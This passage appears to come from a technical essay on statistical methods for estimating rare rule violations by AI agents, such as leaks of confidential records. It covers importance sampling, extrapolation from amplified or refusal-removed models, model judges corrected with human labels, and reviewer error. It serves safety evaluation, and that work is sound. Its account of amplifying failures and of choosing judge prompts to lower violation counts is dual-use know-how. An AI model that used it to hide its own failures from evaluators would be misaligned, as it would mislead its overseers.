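Human reviewers could replace the judge for a single request, since 500 answers would take them about 42 hours. All 313 requests would require 156,500 verdicts and 13,000 hours, plus the pilot. A company that wants one violation rate over its whole distribution of use can draw a new task each time, run the proposal on it once, and average the weighted verdicts, instead of estimating a rate for each request. The formula stays the same, but the proposal has to amplify violations evenly across tasks as well as within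 them.

Sampling fresh tasks also matters because small changes in wording can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer, but for one of the rewrites the estimate was 19%. The average rate over the original and its 25 rewrites would be at least 0.7%, so even an accurate estimate for the original wording is a poor guide to how often users would get a harmful answer.

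### Extending a trend from a less safe model

An alternative to reweighting is to measure the violation rate in several less safe versions of a model and extend the trend to the original. Pernice and Aranguri did this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They created a series of intermediate models by blending, in different proportions, the token scores of Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with its tendency to refuse removed. Where fewer than half the answers complied with a harmful request, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line as the blend approached the original model. Their method, *logit-path extrapolation*, fits this line and extends it to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

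In the main test, Pernice and Aranguri took requests with which the original model had never complied in 100 attempts, and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Their method ranked the requests as well as random sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This shows that the estimates put requests in roughly the right order, but not that the estimates are accurate, because the ranking would be the same if they were all ten times too low.

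GPT-5.4-mini labeled the answers using StrongREJECT's criteria for refusals. People could label them instead for a few requests. With 100 answers at each of five blends, one request would take 500 verdicts, plus those for the initial search.

Pernice and Aranguri point out that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere. It fails, for instance, when blending changes the rate of one kind of violation but not another. Suppose the first kind occurs in 10% of rollouts at one blend and 1% at the next, and keeps falling tenfold with each step, while the second kind stays at 1 in 1,000 throughout. The combined rates at the two measured blends are 10.1% and 1.1%, too close to 10% and 1% to tell apart with a few hundred labels. At the original model, two steps further on, the line predicts a rate of about 1 in 7,700, but the true rate is about 1 in 900.

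### One labelled batch instead of several

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that further reduces the number of labels. ALE applies when developers have trained a model to fail less often and still have the earlier version. It reverses the change that training made to the token probabilities, continuing past the earlier version until failures are common. In the main example, training taught Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens using a function that takes the same time whatever the input. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose timing can reveal something about the secret.

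ALE first has to choose how far to amplify. If it goes too far, nearly every answer fails and the trend flattens out. It finds a suitable point by measuring how far the amplified model's answers have drifted from those of the earlier version. This measurement requires only token probabilities, so nobody had to label the rollouts used in the search, which were about 36,000 of the 50,000 on one set of tests.

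ALE then labels a single batch of 1,024 rollouts at the chosen point. The share of failures gives the rate there. The slope of the trend comes from the same failures. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average slope of the log-probabilities of those answers, with each answer counted as often as the model produces it. The token probabilities give the slope for each sampled failure, and ALE takes the average. If a is the amplification at the labelled batch, b is the amplification at the model of interest, and s is the average slope, the estimated rate is

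rate at b = (rate at a) × exp(−(a − b) × s).

In the example, 124 of the 1,024 amplified answers failed, or about 12%, and the line has to extend from there to a much lower failure rate. If the trained model's true rate were 1 in 100,000, a 10% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of task and model, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate in 37 cases. The comparison includes only cases in which the direct count found at least five failures, because estimates of rarer failures can't be checked well. If the 41 cases were a random sample of all future uses, the exact binomial upper bound on how often ALE misses by more than a factor of three would be 21%.

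They also used the same labels for importance sampling, and compared the two estimates. On short pieces of code, which could fail in only one way, both worked well. Importance sampling with a proposal chosen using a labelled pilot, like that of Angell and colleagues, was the most accurate but took about four times as many labels as ALE. On longer functions, the results depended on whether the amplified model failed in the same ways as the original. The table gives five of the twelve cases, with each estimate as a multiple of the direct count.

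| Coding task and model version | Direct count | ALE's trend | Importance sampling, same labels | Original failures whose code also appeared under amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329, later version | 1 in 8,300 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Task 502, later version | 1 in 12,500 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Task 347, later version | 1 in 900 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 61% |
| Task 329, earlier version | 1 in 260 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
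| Task 400, later version | 1 in 5,300 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so the calculated uncertainty did not reveal the error. The trend's estimate was much closer in that row, but it was eight times too low in the second.

A parser labelled the short pieces of code, and executable tests labelled the functions. People could do the labelling instead, because all the labels are in one batch and reading 1,024 rollouts takes about 85 hours, but they might reach different verdicts. In task 502, which converts a data file from one format to another, every failure in the direct counts for two later versions loaded the file safely but didn't catch one type of error. The test marked these as security failures, although they showed no unsafe behaviour. A reviewer might have passed them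 all, which would have made the measured violation rate zero.

ALE also works with fewer labels. On 49 short-code cases, 39 estimates were within a factor of three with 256 labels, and 35 were with 64. When the 1,024 labels were used on random answers from the model itself, 30 of the 49 cases showed no failures.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues reached much rarer events with *Iterative Unalignment*, which trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original so that it doesn't keep producing the same few violations. The method adjusts the penalty during training according to how much the weights vary.

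Checking the results required events with known probabilities. Most of the 319 events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in an answer of up to 50 tokens. Every ordinary answer helps estimate the rate of such an event, even if the token never appears, because the model assigns the token a probability at each position. Adding these probabilities up to the token's first appearance gives an unbiased estimate of the event's rate, which is precise even when that rate is one in a billion. There is no such formula for the disclosure of a confidential record.

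For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 samples gave an estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Random sampling would have needed about 92 million. For single-token events in this range, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the computation for training the copy. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average.

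The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in a set order, the largest saving in samples was 2,090-fold, and 35-fold with training included. When the words could appear in any order, the largest savings were 196-fold and 11-fold, respectively. For the most common of the ordered events, at about 1 in 400, the method used about 60 times as much computation as random sampling. The extra computation would matter less to a company that pays mainly for labels, because the number of samples still fell from 1,156 to 96.

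A program checked for the tokens, and in one set of experiments a simple word-count classifier scored profanity. Human reviewers could judge the final 1,100 rollouts in about 92 hours, but they could not label the training rollouts. Each copy trained on 38,400 rollouts, and the method used a verdict on each one to adjust the penalty, so one copy alone required more verdicts than the 29,956 labels in the office agent's simplest test. A model judge could supply these verdicts, because errors during training affect only the precision of the final estimate. The method also needs a quantity that rises smoothly as the model gets closer to a violation. For a token, its probability works well. For a leak that depends on meaning and on who the recipient is, developers would have to invent a substitute, and the estimate could miss any kind of leak that the substitute ignored.

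### Splitting a rare event into stages

A very small probability can also be written as a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-billion chance, for example, is the chance of passing nine successive stages that each have a one-in-ten chance. *Multilevel splitting* keeps the samples that come closest to the event, generates new ones near them, and repeats this until some samples reach the event. For the office agent, the stages might be opening a confidential file, quoting from it, and addressing the message to the wrong person. The estimate would not include leaks that happened in some other way.

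In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used splitting on transformers with one to four layers to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice over random inputs. They report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no examples of the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero. Their method searches the model's internal activations and avoids many of these zeros, but it is unbiased only if a fitted model of ordinary activations is correct. The labels came from the model's output scores, and human labels couldn't replace them because the search produces activations with no text for anyone to read.

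Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a method that works with readable text and keeps many partly written answers at once. At set points, it copies the answers that look likely to end in a violation and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that their total weight stays the same. The original model writes all the text, and the estimate of the violation rate is unbiased however the method groups the answers.

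The reduction in samples was modest. On one story prompt with a toxic-answer rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best way of grouping answers needed about half as many samples as random sampling, while grouping them by toxicity score alone needed 2.6 times as many. A toxicity classifier and the StrongREJECT judge labeled the answers. People could judge the finished answers instead, but each estimate on the story prompts used 14,336 samples, which would take about 1,200 hours to read.

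Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the definition of a violation after sampling. When they lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, the estimates from two proposal-based methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, were about 60% too low. The proposals were designed to produce the most toxic answers, so they rarely produced the milder ones that now counted as violations. The weighted-ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A company that broadened its definition of "confidential" after a test would face the same problem if it reused its stored rollouts.

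### Forecasting from the worst prompts seen

Some prompts are far more likely than others to lead to a violation, and a system in wide use will receive prompts worse than any in its tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how bad the worst of these will be in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the highest values follow a regular pattern, so a forecaster can fit a curve to the worst few prompts in a test and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

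The forecast needs a violation probability for each test prompt. Angell and colleagues explain that Jones and colleagues found this impractical to measure by sampling, and instead used the model's probability of writing one fixed harmful text. This requires no labels, but a model can violate a rule in many other ways.

Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their own importance-sampling estimates. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose violation probability is at most t, the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds t is

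1 − F(t)^n.

They took 7,725 rewritten requests, estimated F from 30% of them, and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. The test was easier than a real forecast, though. Each original request had 25 rewrites, and a random split almost always puts some of them in both groups, so the "new" prompts were mostly rewordings of ones already measured. It would also be hard to replace the judge's labels with human ones, because at 500 verdicts per prompt, people would have to make about 1.2 million verdicts for the 30% alone.

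Noise can make a forecast too high. Suppose 2,000 prompts each have a violation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tester samples 1,000 answers to each. By chance, the worst prompt will typically show about six violations, six times the expected number, and a curve fitted to the worst few prompts will rise too steeply. A forecast can also be too high because the pattern in the tail ends. If the worst of 1,000 prompts has a violation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the worst prompt's probability grows tenfold with every tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast for ten million prompts is a probability of ten, which is impossible. Extrapolating on a different scale keeps the forecast below one, but the forecaster still has to assume that the pattern continues.

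The forecast can also be much too low if the test is missing some kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 refers to a merger, and the agent always leaks when it sees one. A test of 2,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt, and the other prompts give no sign of the problem. These leaks alone would bring the agent's failure rate up to the target. Pernice and Aranguri raise a related doubt, that the pattern may reflect the mix of prompts in a data set more than the model's behaviour. Forecasts that replay real conversations through a new model take their mix from actual use, but they too cover only the kinds of prompts in the sample.

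### Why a low estimate is not a certificate

Importance sampling can show with confidence that an agent breaks its rules too often. An unbiased estimate that can't be negative has at most a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding 20 times the true rate, because otherwise its average would be higher than the true rate. If the estimate is 1 in 100, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 1 in 2,000, and reject the agent. This holds even if the proposal was built badly, as long as every violation has some chance of appearing and the labels are correct.

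A low estimate carries no matching guarantee, because it can mean either that violations are rare or that the proposal rarely produces them. Probabilities add up to one, so a proposal can make at most 1% of the original agent's behaviour a hundred times more likely. If the company knew that every violation fell within that 1%, 299 clean labels would certify the agent at 1 in 10,000, much as with a screening score that never misses a violation. If violations could occur anywhere in the agent's behaviour, the company would still need about 30,000 clean labels.

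A sample shows little sign of having missed a kind of violation. Testers often check how evenly the weights are spread. Yang and colleagues use this check to guide training, but warn that it covers only violations that have appeared in the sample. Reichherzer and colleagues saw this problem when they amplified their models more strongly than ALE recommends. At three steps beyond the recommended point, the median error over 35 cases was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At two steps beyond, a single answer had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that case, and this answer didn't appear in the batch sampled at three steps.

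The company can insure against this by drawing a share a of its rollouts from the original agent. Suppose the agent has a kind of violation that occurs at the target rate ε and that the proposal never produces. Each rollout then has a probability of aε of showing it, and a 1 − δ chance of seeing at least one takes about

n = ln(1/δ) ÷ (a × ε) labels.

| Share drawn from the original agent | Total labels for 1 in 10,000 | Of these, from the proposal |
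|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | none |
| 50% | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 300,000 | 270,000 |
| 1% | 3 million | 2.97 million |

Every row includes the same 30,000 labels on original rollouts from the plain random test. A smaller experiment might have 1,000 labels, with 500 of them on original rollouts. If all 500 are clean, they only limit the rate of a missed kind of violation to at most 1 in 167, even if the estimate from the whole experiment is 1 in 10,000.

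Mixing in the original model at each token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives a weaker guarantee than drawing whole rollouts from it. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model for the first five tokens, and the original model generates the rest, every answer keeps at least 1/32 of its original probability. Drawing about 3% of whole rollouts from the original model would give the same guarantee, which corresponds to 960,000 labels. With 50 tokens of mixing, the guaranteed share would be less than one in a thousand trillion.

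The company can still use these methods, as it can a screening score of unknown sensitivity, to decide whether an agent is ready for the full test. If 1,024 amplified rollouts suggest a violation rate of 1 in 20,000, the agent would probably fail the zero-violation test, and the developers would do better to fix the leaks those rollouts revealed before paying for the test.

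## Experiments that combine a model judge with human labels

A model judge can label millions of ordinary rollouts at little cost, without changing the agent or its tasks. It will miss some violations and raise false alarms, but evaluators can correct its count with a smaller set of human labels. Either of the two standard corrections can reduce the number of human labels needed when failures are common. When failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000, neither saves many labels unless the judge almost never raises a false alarm.

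### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, f its false-alarm rate, and q the share of rollouts it flags. The flagged rollouts are the violations it recognises plus the harmless rollouts it flags by mistake, so

q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the estimate

p̂ = (q̂ − f̂) ÷ (ŝ − f̂),

where the hats mark values measured from samples. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The company measures q by running the judge on M rollouts, s from n₁ rollouts that people have found to be violations, and f from n₀ that people have found to be harmless. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate variance, which in this notation is

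variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/M + p² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀] ÷ (s − f)².

Suppose the office agent breaks the rule in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and its judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The company wants a standard error of 1 in 20,000, which is half the violation rate. If people label random rollouts directly, they need about 40,000 labels, which is p(1 − p) divided by the square of the standard error, where p is the violation rate. About four of those rollouts would contain violations.

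The judge flags about 101 of every 10,000 rollouts, and about 100 of those are false alarms. To estimate the violation rate, the company has to subtract the false alarms, so it must know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it measures 1% when the true figure is 1.01%, it will estimate about 2.1 violations per 10,000 instead of 1. Reaching the desired standard error takes about 5 million human labels on harmless rollouts, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. That is about 230 reviewer-years of work and 125 times as many labels as direct labelling needs. A random sample of that size would also contain about 500 violations, and counting them without the judge would give a standard error of about 1 in 220,000.

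The judge's sensitivity can be measured much less precisely. Using 90% when the true figure is 80% lowers the estimate by only about 11%. The company still has to show that the judge doesn't miss nearly all violations, which takes as many human labels here as for any other screen.

The rollouts that people label also have to resemble those that the judge labels. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared a safety judge's verdicts on 200 answers with one author's. The judge caught 76% of the unsafe answers, 81% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, and it agreed with the human on 80% overall. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 17 of 104 safe answers, or 16%. Yet it flagged only 0.63% of all the answers from one of the models, Gemma 3n E4B. With these numbers, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a violation rate of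 minus 26%. Nearly half of the 200 answers were unsafe, so they can't have been typical of Gemma's. The paper did not apply the correction and used the judge only to find failures.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. It doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's error rates. People label n random rollouts, and the judge labels the same n and another N. If V is the human verdict and J the judge's, with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

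p̂ = (average V on the n) + λ × (average J on the N − average J on the n).

In the original version λ is 1, so the estimate is the judge's violation rate on the large set plus the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the small set. This is right on average however bad the judge is. Its variance is

Var(V − J)/n + Var(J)/N.

The tuned version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so it relies less on a worse judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the variance, for large samples, as

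Humans label n randomly sampled outputs, and a model judge labels those outputs plus N others drawn from the same distribution. If the judge's labels are weighted to minimize variance, the variance of the estimated violation rate is approximately [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)], where ρ² = (s − f)² × p(1 − p) ÷ (q(1 − q)). Here p is the true violation rate, taking human labels as correct, and ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. The judge flags a fraction s of violations, a fraction f of compliant outputs, and a fraction q of all outputs.

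Here ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. If the judge labels far more rollouts than people do, the tuned version reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ².

For the office agent, the judge raises about 111 false alarms for every violation it catches, so ρ² is only about 0.008. The tuned version therefore needs about 39,700 labels instead of 40,000, which saves about 26 hours of reading. It gives the judge a weight λ of only about 0.009. The original version gives the judge full weight and needs about 4 million labels.

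### How rare false alarms must be

The table shows how many human labels each method needs to reach a standard error of 1 in 20,000, if the judge's sensitivity stays at 90% and its verdicts are unlimited. Direct labelling needs 40,000 labels.

| Judge's false-alarm rate | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | Prediction-powered, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 million | 4 million | 39,700 |
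| 1 in 1,000 | 495,000 | 404,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 44,000 | 22,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 7,600 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction starts to save labels when the judge's false-alarm rate falls below about 1 in 12,400, and the untuned prediction-powered estimate does so below about 1 in 11,100. The tuned prediction-powered estimate saves a tenth of the labels at a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,400 and half at about 1 in 13,900. The judge therefore saves many labels only if it raises false alarms about as rarely as the agent breaks the rule.

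The Rogan-Gladen column also leaves out the labels needed to find known violations. The bottom row requires about 47 known violations, and finding that many by labeling outputs at random would take about 470,000 labels.

These variances are least reliable when there are few labels. In 7,600 random rollouts, the office agent would commit less than one violation on average. If people find none, the tuned method estimates the correlation as zero and so sets λ to zero. The estimated violation rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, whether the judge flagged ten rollouts or ten thousand. *Noisy but Valid* also presents prediction-powered inference as a test of whether a failure rate is at or above a threshold. If such a test used that standard error without correction, it would certify the office agent after ten clean labels, just as the textbook interval would.

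Fixing λ at 1 avoids this but makes the estimate very noisy. With 29,956 human labels, its standard error is nearly six times the target rate. The zero-violation test can certify the agent with the same labels.

### Eight models judging one another

Choi and colleagues tested how often a judge saves human labels when failures are common. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs per benchmark. The benchmarks were 8,000 text questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro, all multiple-choice. The correct answers were known, so Choi and colleagues could measure each judge's error rates and calculate how many human labels the Rogan-Gladen correction would need. With unlimited judge verdicts, it saves labels if

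A < p(1 − p), where A = [p√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]² ÷ (s − f)².

Only 6 of the 56 pairs met this condition on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, which would need 31% fewer human labels than direct labelling. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of Sonnet's verdicts were right, but the correction would need four times as many human labels as direct labelling. A judge that accepts nearly every answer from a strong model is usually right, but its verdicts do little to help the evaluator find the wrong answers.

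The calculation favours the judge because it assumes that evaluators know the judge's error rates well enough to divide their labels between right and wrong answers in the best proportion, and that finding those answers takes no effort.

The cost of running the judge narrows the range further. If a verdict from the judge costs c_J and a human label costs c_H, the judge saves money when

(√A + √(D × c_J/c_H))² < p(1 − p), where D = q(1 − q) ÷ (s − f)².

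This condition doesn't depend on the desired precision, because a stricter standard error raises both costs in proportion. For the six pairs that saved labels, using the judge saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55. At the roughly $4.17 per label that the office agent's reviewer costs, four of the six pairs would save money. The office agent's own judge fails the condition at any label price, because its A is about 125 times p(1 − p).

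Part of this poor result comes from the correction itself. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and 70% of its verdicts were right. These figures imply that about 41% of the answers it judged were correct. At that rate, the Rogan-Gladen correction would need about four times as many human labels as direct labelling, while tuned prediction-powered inference would need about 20% fewer than direct labelling. Rogan-Gladen uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors, although a random sample of those labels also gives a direct estimate of the failure rate.

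These error rates are far higher than those a safety certificate would concern. Claude Sonnet 5 got 13% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong and GPT-5.4 nano got 59% wrong. On MMMU-Pro, even the best model got 36.5% wrong. The judges rarely reduced the number of human labels needed at these error rates, and they would do worse at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 unless they raised far fewer false alarms.

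### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

A valid correction can also make a test much less likely to detect a true effect. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses using labels from 18 models on 37 social-science tasks. With just 100 human labels, the tests found effects that didn't exist about 10% of the time. Mixing human and model labels without correction raised this to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections brought false findings down to the intended level, but the share of real effects that went undetected rose by up to 60 percentage points. In a certification test, the equivalent would be passing fewer bad agents but failing many more good ones.

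The choice of judge can decide the result if nobody corrects for the judge's errors. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of their instructions. A company could do the same by trying several judge prompts and reporting the one that flagged the fewest violations. Prediction-powered inference with λ fixed in advance removes this bias if people label fresh rollouts after the company has chosen the prompt.

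### Judges with bounded errors

Shen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of human labels needed by limiting how bad the judge can be. Their method, *constrained maximum likelihood estimation*, finds the values of p, s and f that make all the human and judge verdicts most probable, while keeping s and f within 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. Such an interval has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a starting assumption. The intervals narrow as labels accumulate. A second version sorts the rollouts into groups by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately.

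The experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers from the model Alpaca-7B. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference, and the grouped version reduced it by up to about 30%. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so reaching the same error would take fewer labels by about the same percentages. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

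The lowest failure rate tested was 1%, in a simulation where the judge had a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and people labelled 100 items. The combined estimate had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 7.7 percentage points, whereas the human labels alone would have given an error of about 1 point. At a failure rate of 2%, the same judge reduced the error from 1.4 points with human labels alone to about 1.2.

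Shen and colleagues warn that the method can struggle when the human labels include very few failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no failures. When that happens, the interval for the judge's sensitivity depends only on the starting assumption and runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the true value of 99%.

A company might also treat the judge's error rates from earlier tests as fixed. Shen and colleagues show that an error in these rates biases the estimate, and that adding more rollouts in the same proportions does not remove the bias. When failures are rare, the bias comes mostly from error in the false-alarm rate. Suppose the company assumes that the office judge's false-alarm rate is 1%, but the true figure is 1.1%. With a very large number of judge verdicts, the estimated violation rate approaches 12 in 10,000, when the true rate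 is 1 in 10,000. If the company's figure is too high by the same amount, the estimated violation rate falls to zero.

A lower limit on the sensitivity is much more useful than an approximate false-alarm rate. False alarms can only increase the number of flags, so p is at most q/s. If the judge flags fewer than 0.9 of every 10,000 rollouts and catches at least 90% of violations, the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, and nobody has to label the new agent's rollouts. The office judge flags over a hundred times too many rollouts for this bound to be low enough, so the company would have to use the 333-label test, which assumes the same sensitivity.

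### Using the judge to choose what people read

The two corrections use human labels on rollouts chosen without regard to the judge's verdict. In *stratified sampling*, the company sorts the rollouts into groups, called strata, has people label a random sample from each, and weights each group's violation rate by the group's share of all rollouts. The estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor. The most efficient division of labels is *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group a number of labels proportional to

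(group's share of rollouts) × √(v(1 − v)),

where v is the violation rate in that group.

Suppose the company sorts the office agent's rollouts by whether the judge flagged them. Neyman allocation then reaches the standard error of 1 in 20,000 with about 6,700 labels instead of 40,000. About 1,550 of the 6,700 go to flagged rollouts, which are only 1% of all rollouts. Under tuned prediction-powered inference, the same judge reduced the number of labels needed by less than 1%.

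However, this saving is misleading for a certificate. The other 5,150 labels have only about a 5% chance of including a violation that the judge missed. If unflagged violations were ten times as common, enough on their own to bring the agent up to the target rate, these labels would still have a 60% chance of including none. The company still needs about 30,000 clean labels to certify the agent, unless it already knows that the judge misses few violations.

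Neyman allocation also requires each group's violation rate in advance. Choi and colleagues estimate these rates from a pilot of ten labels per group, and add half an observation to each count so that no group appears to have zero variance. If the pilot finds no violations, every group gets the same estimated rate, 4.5%. The method then splits the remaining labels almost exactly in proportion to group size, which is hardly better than a plain random sample when violations are rare.

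When failures are common, grouping can help a little. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 labels. A plain random sample would have a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Allocating labels in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points, and ideal Neyman allocation reduced it to 2.41, so grouping required roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same precision. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers fell into one or two groups.

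### Experiments with other sampling schemes

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight sampling schemes on nine image classifiers with error rates of 5% to 43%, and on two models that predict steering angles. They used budgets of 50 to 800 labels and repeated each test 30 times. Most schemes used a score, such as the classifier's confidence, to pick or group images. At 200 labels, most schemes estimated accuracy about as well as plain random sampling, and two were often worse.

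The schemes found many more mistakes than random sampling did. On handwritten digits, random samples of 200 images contained about 15 errors on average. Picking images in proportion to the classifier's lack of confidence raised this to about 70, with similarly accurate estimates. A scheme called DeepEST found 80, but its estimates were less accurate.

One scheme chose groups of images in proportion to each group's summed uncertainty, and it sometimes produced very inaccurate estimates. When the sample included a misclassified image whose score had given no sign of error, that image received a very large weight. In 3 of the 27 combinations of classifier and score, the scheme's error was larger with 800 labels than with 50.

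*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with seven schemes on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified reviews as positive or negative with error rates of about 8% to 11%. Plain random sampling was among the most accurate schemes. With 200 labels, stratified sampling by confidence found 70 to 79 errors, compared with 17 to 22 for random sampling, but it estimated accuracy less well than most other schemes.

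*Active testing* uses a second model, a surrogate, to predict which labels would be most informative. The evaluator then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection of items. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for large models. Their surrogate learns from examples in its prompt, can be smaller than the model under test, and doesn't need updating as labels arrive. They also estimate the method's error from a single run, which matters to a company that can afford the labels only once.

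*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates Neyman allocation from a surrogate's behaviour, without first labelling a pilot sample. Its estimates had lower error than uniform random sampling on every benchmark, pair of models and label budget tested, and came close to those of ideal Neyman allocation. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. One benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has only 198 hard science questions, so a single wrong answer gives a model an error rate of 1 in 198. Results on that benchmark therefore provide little evidence about rates below 1 in 1,000.

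Failures were rarer in Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, but its aim was to find prompts that could cause one. They took 5,694 prompts, had a model answer each five times, and trained a classifier to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer. They then collected another 150 answers per prompt to find which of these could fail. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which gave unsafe answers 7.5% of the time, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the prompts that then failed. For Gemma, whose rate was 0.63% (still 63 times the office agent's target), it contained 19%. Both figures beat the 10% expected by chance, but most of the prompts that failed were outside the top tenth.

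*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) addresses problems with a million or more ordinary items for every rare one. One example is record linkage, which means deciding which entries in two databases refer to the same person. The method starts with a model of how likely each item is to be positive, chooses which items to label to make the estimate as precise as possible, and updates its choices as labels arrive. With the same number of labels, its mean squared error was lower on average than that of earlier methods. Two entries for the same person usually share a name, an address or a date of birth, so a simple similarity score can find most of the matches, but the office agent's leaks may have no such common feature.

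## Mistakes by the human reviewers

The tests so far assume the reviewers' labels are correct, and evaluators who correct for a model judge's errors measure those errors against human labels. But reviewers overlook some violations and report some harmless rollouts. The company can recheck a false report in a few minutes, but an overlooked violation can lead to a false certificate, and evaluators can't detect it from the labels.

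### Overlooked violations

Let s be the reviewers' sensitivity, and suppose for now that they never report a harmless rollout. A random rollout then leads to a report with probability s × p. If n rollouts lead to no reports, the rule of three puts s × p below 3/n, so

p < 3/(s × n).

The company therefore needs 1/s times as many labels as it would with perfect reviewers. If it stops at 29,956 labels anyway, an agent exactly at the target rate has more than a 5% chance of passing.

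| Violations that reviewers recognise | Labels for 1 in 10,000 | Reviewer hours | Chance that an agent at the target passes with 29,956 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29,956 | 2,500 | 5% |
| 90% | 33,300 | 2,800 | 7% |
| 70% | 42,800 | 3,600 | 12% |
| 50% | 59,900 | 5,000 | 22% |
| 10% | 299,600 | 25,000 | 74% |

Veterinarians use the same formula to show that a region is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives a sample of 106 herds for 95% confidence that fewer than 3.5% are infected, assuming that the blood test has a sensitivity of 80%. The test's sensitivity was 83% in experiments, 59% in an early field study in Bulgaria, and 75% to 80% in later field trials. At 59% sensitivity, 106 clean herds would only show that fewer than 4.7% were infected, and the survey would need 144 herds to show that fewer than 3.5% were. A company likewise has to find out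 what share of rule violations its reviewers catch.

### Rare violations are easier to miss

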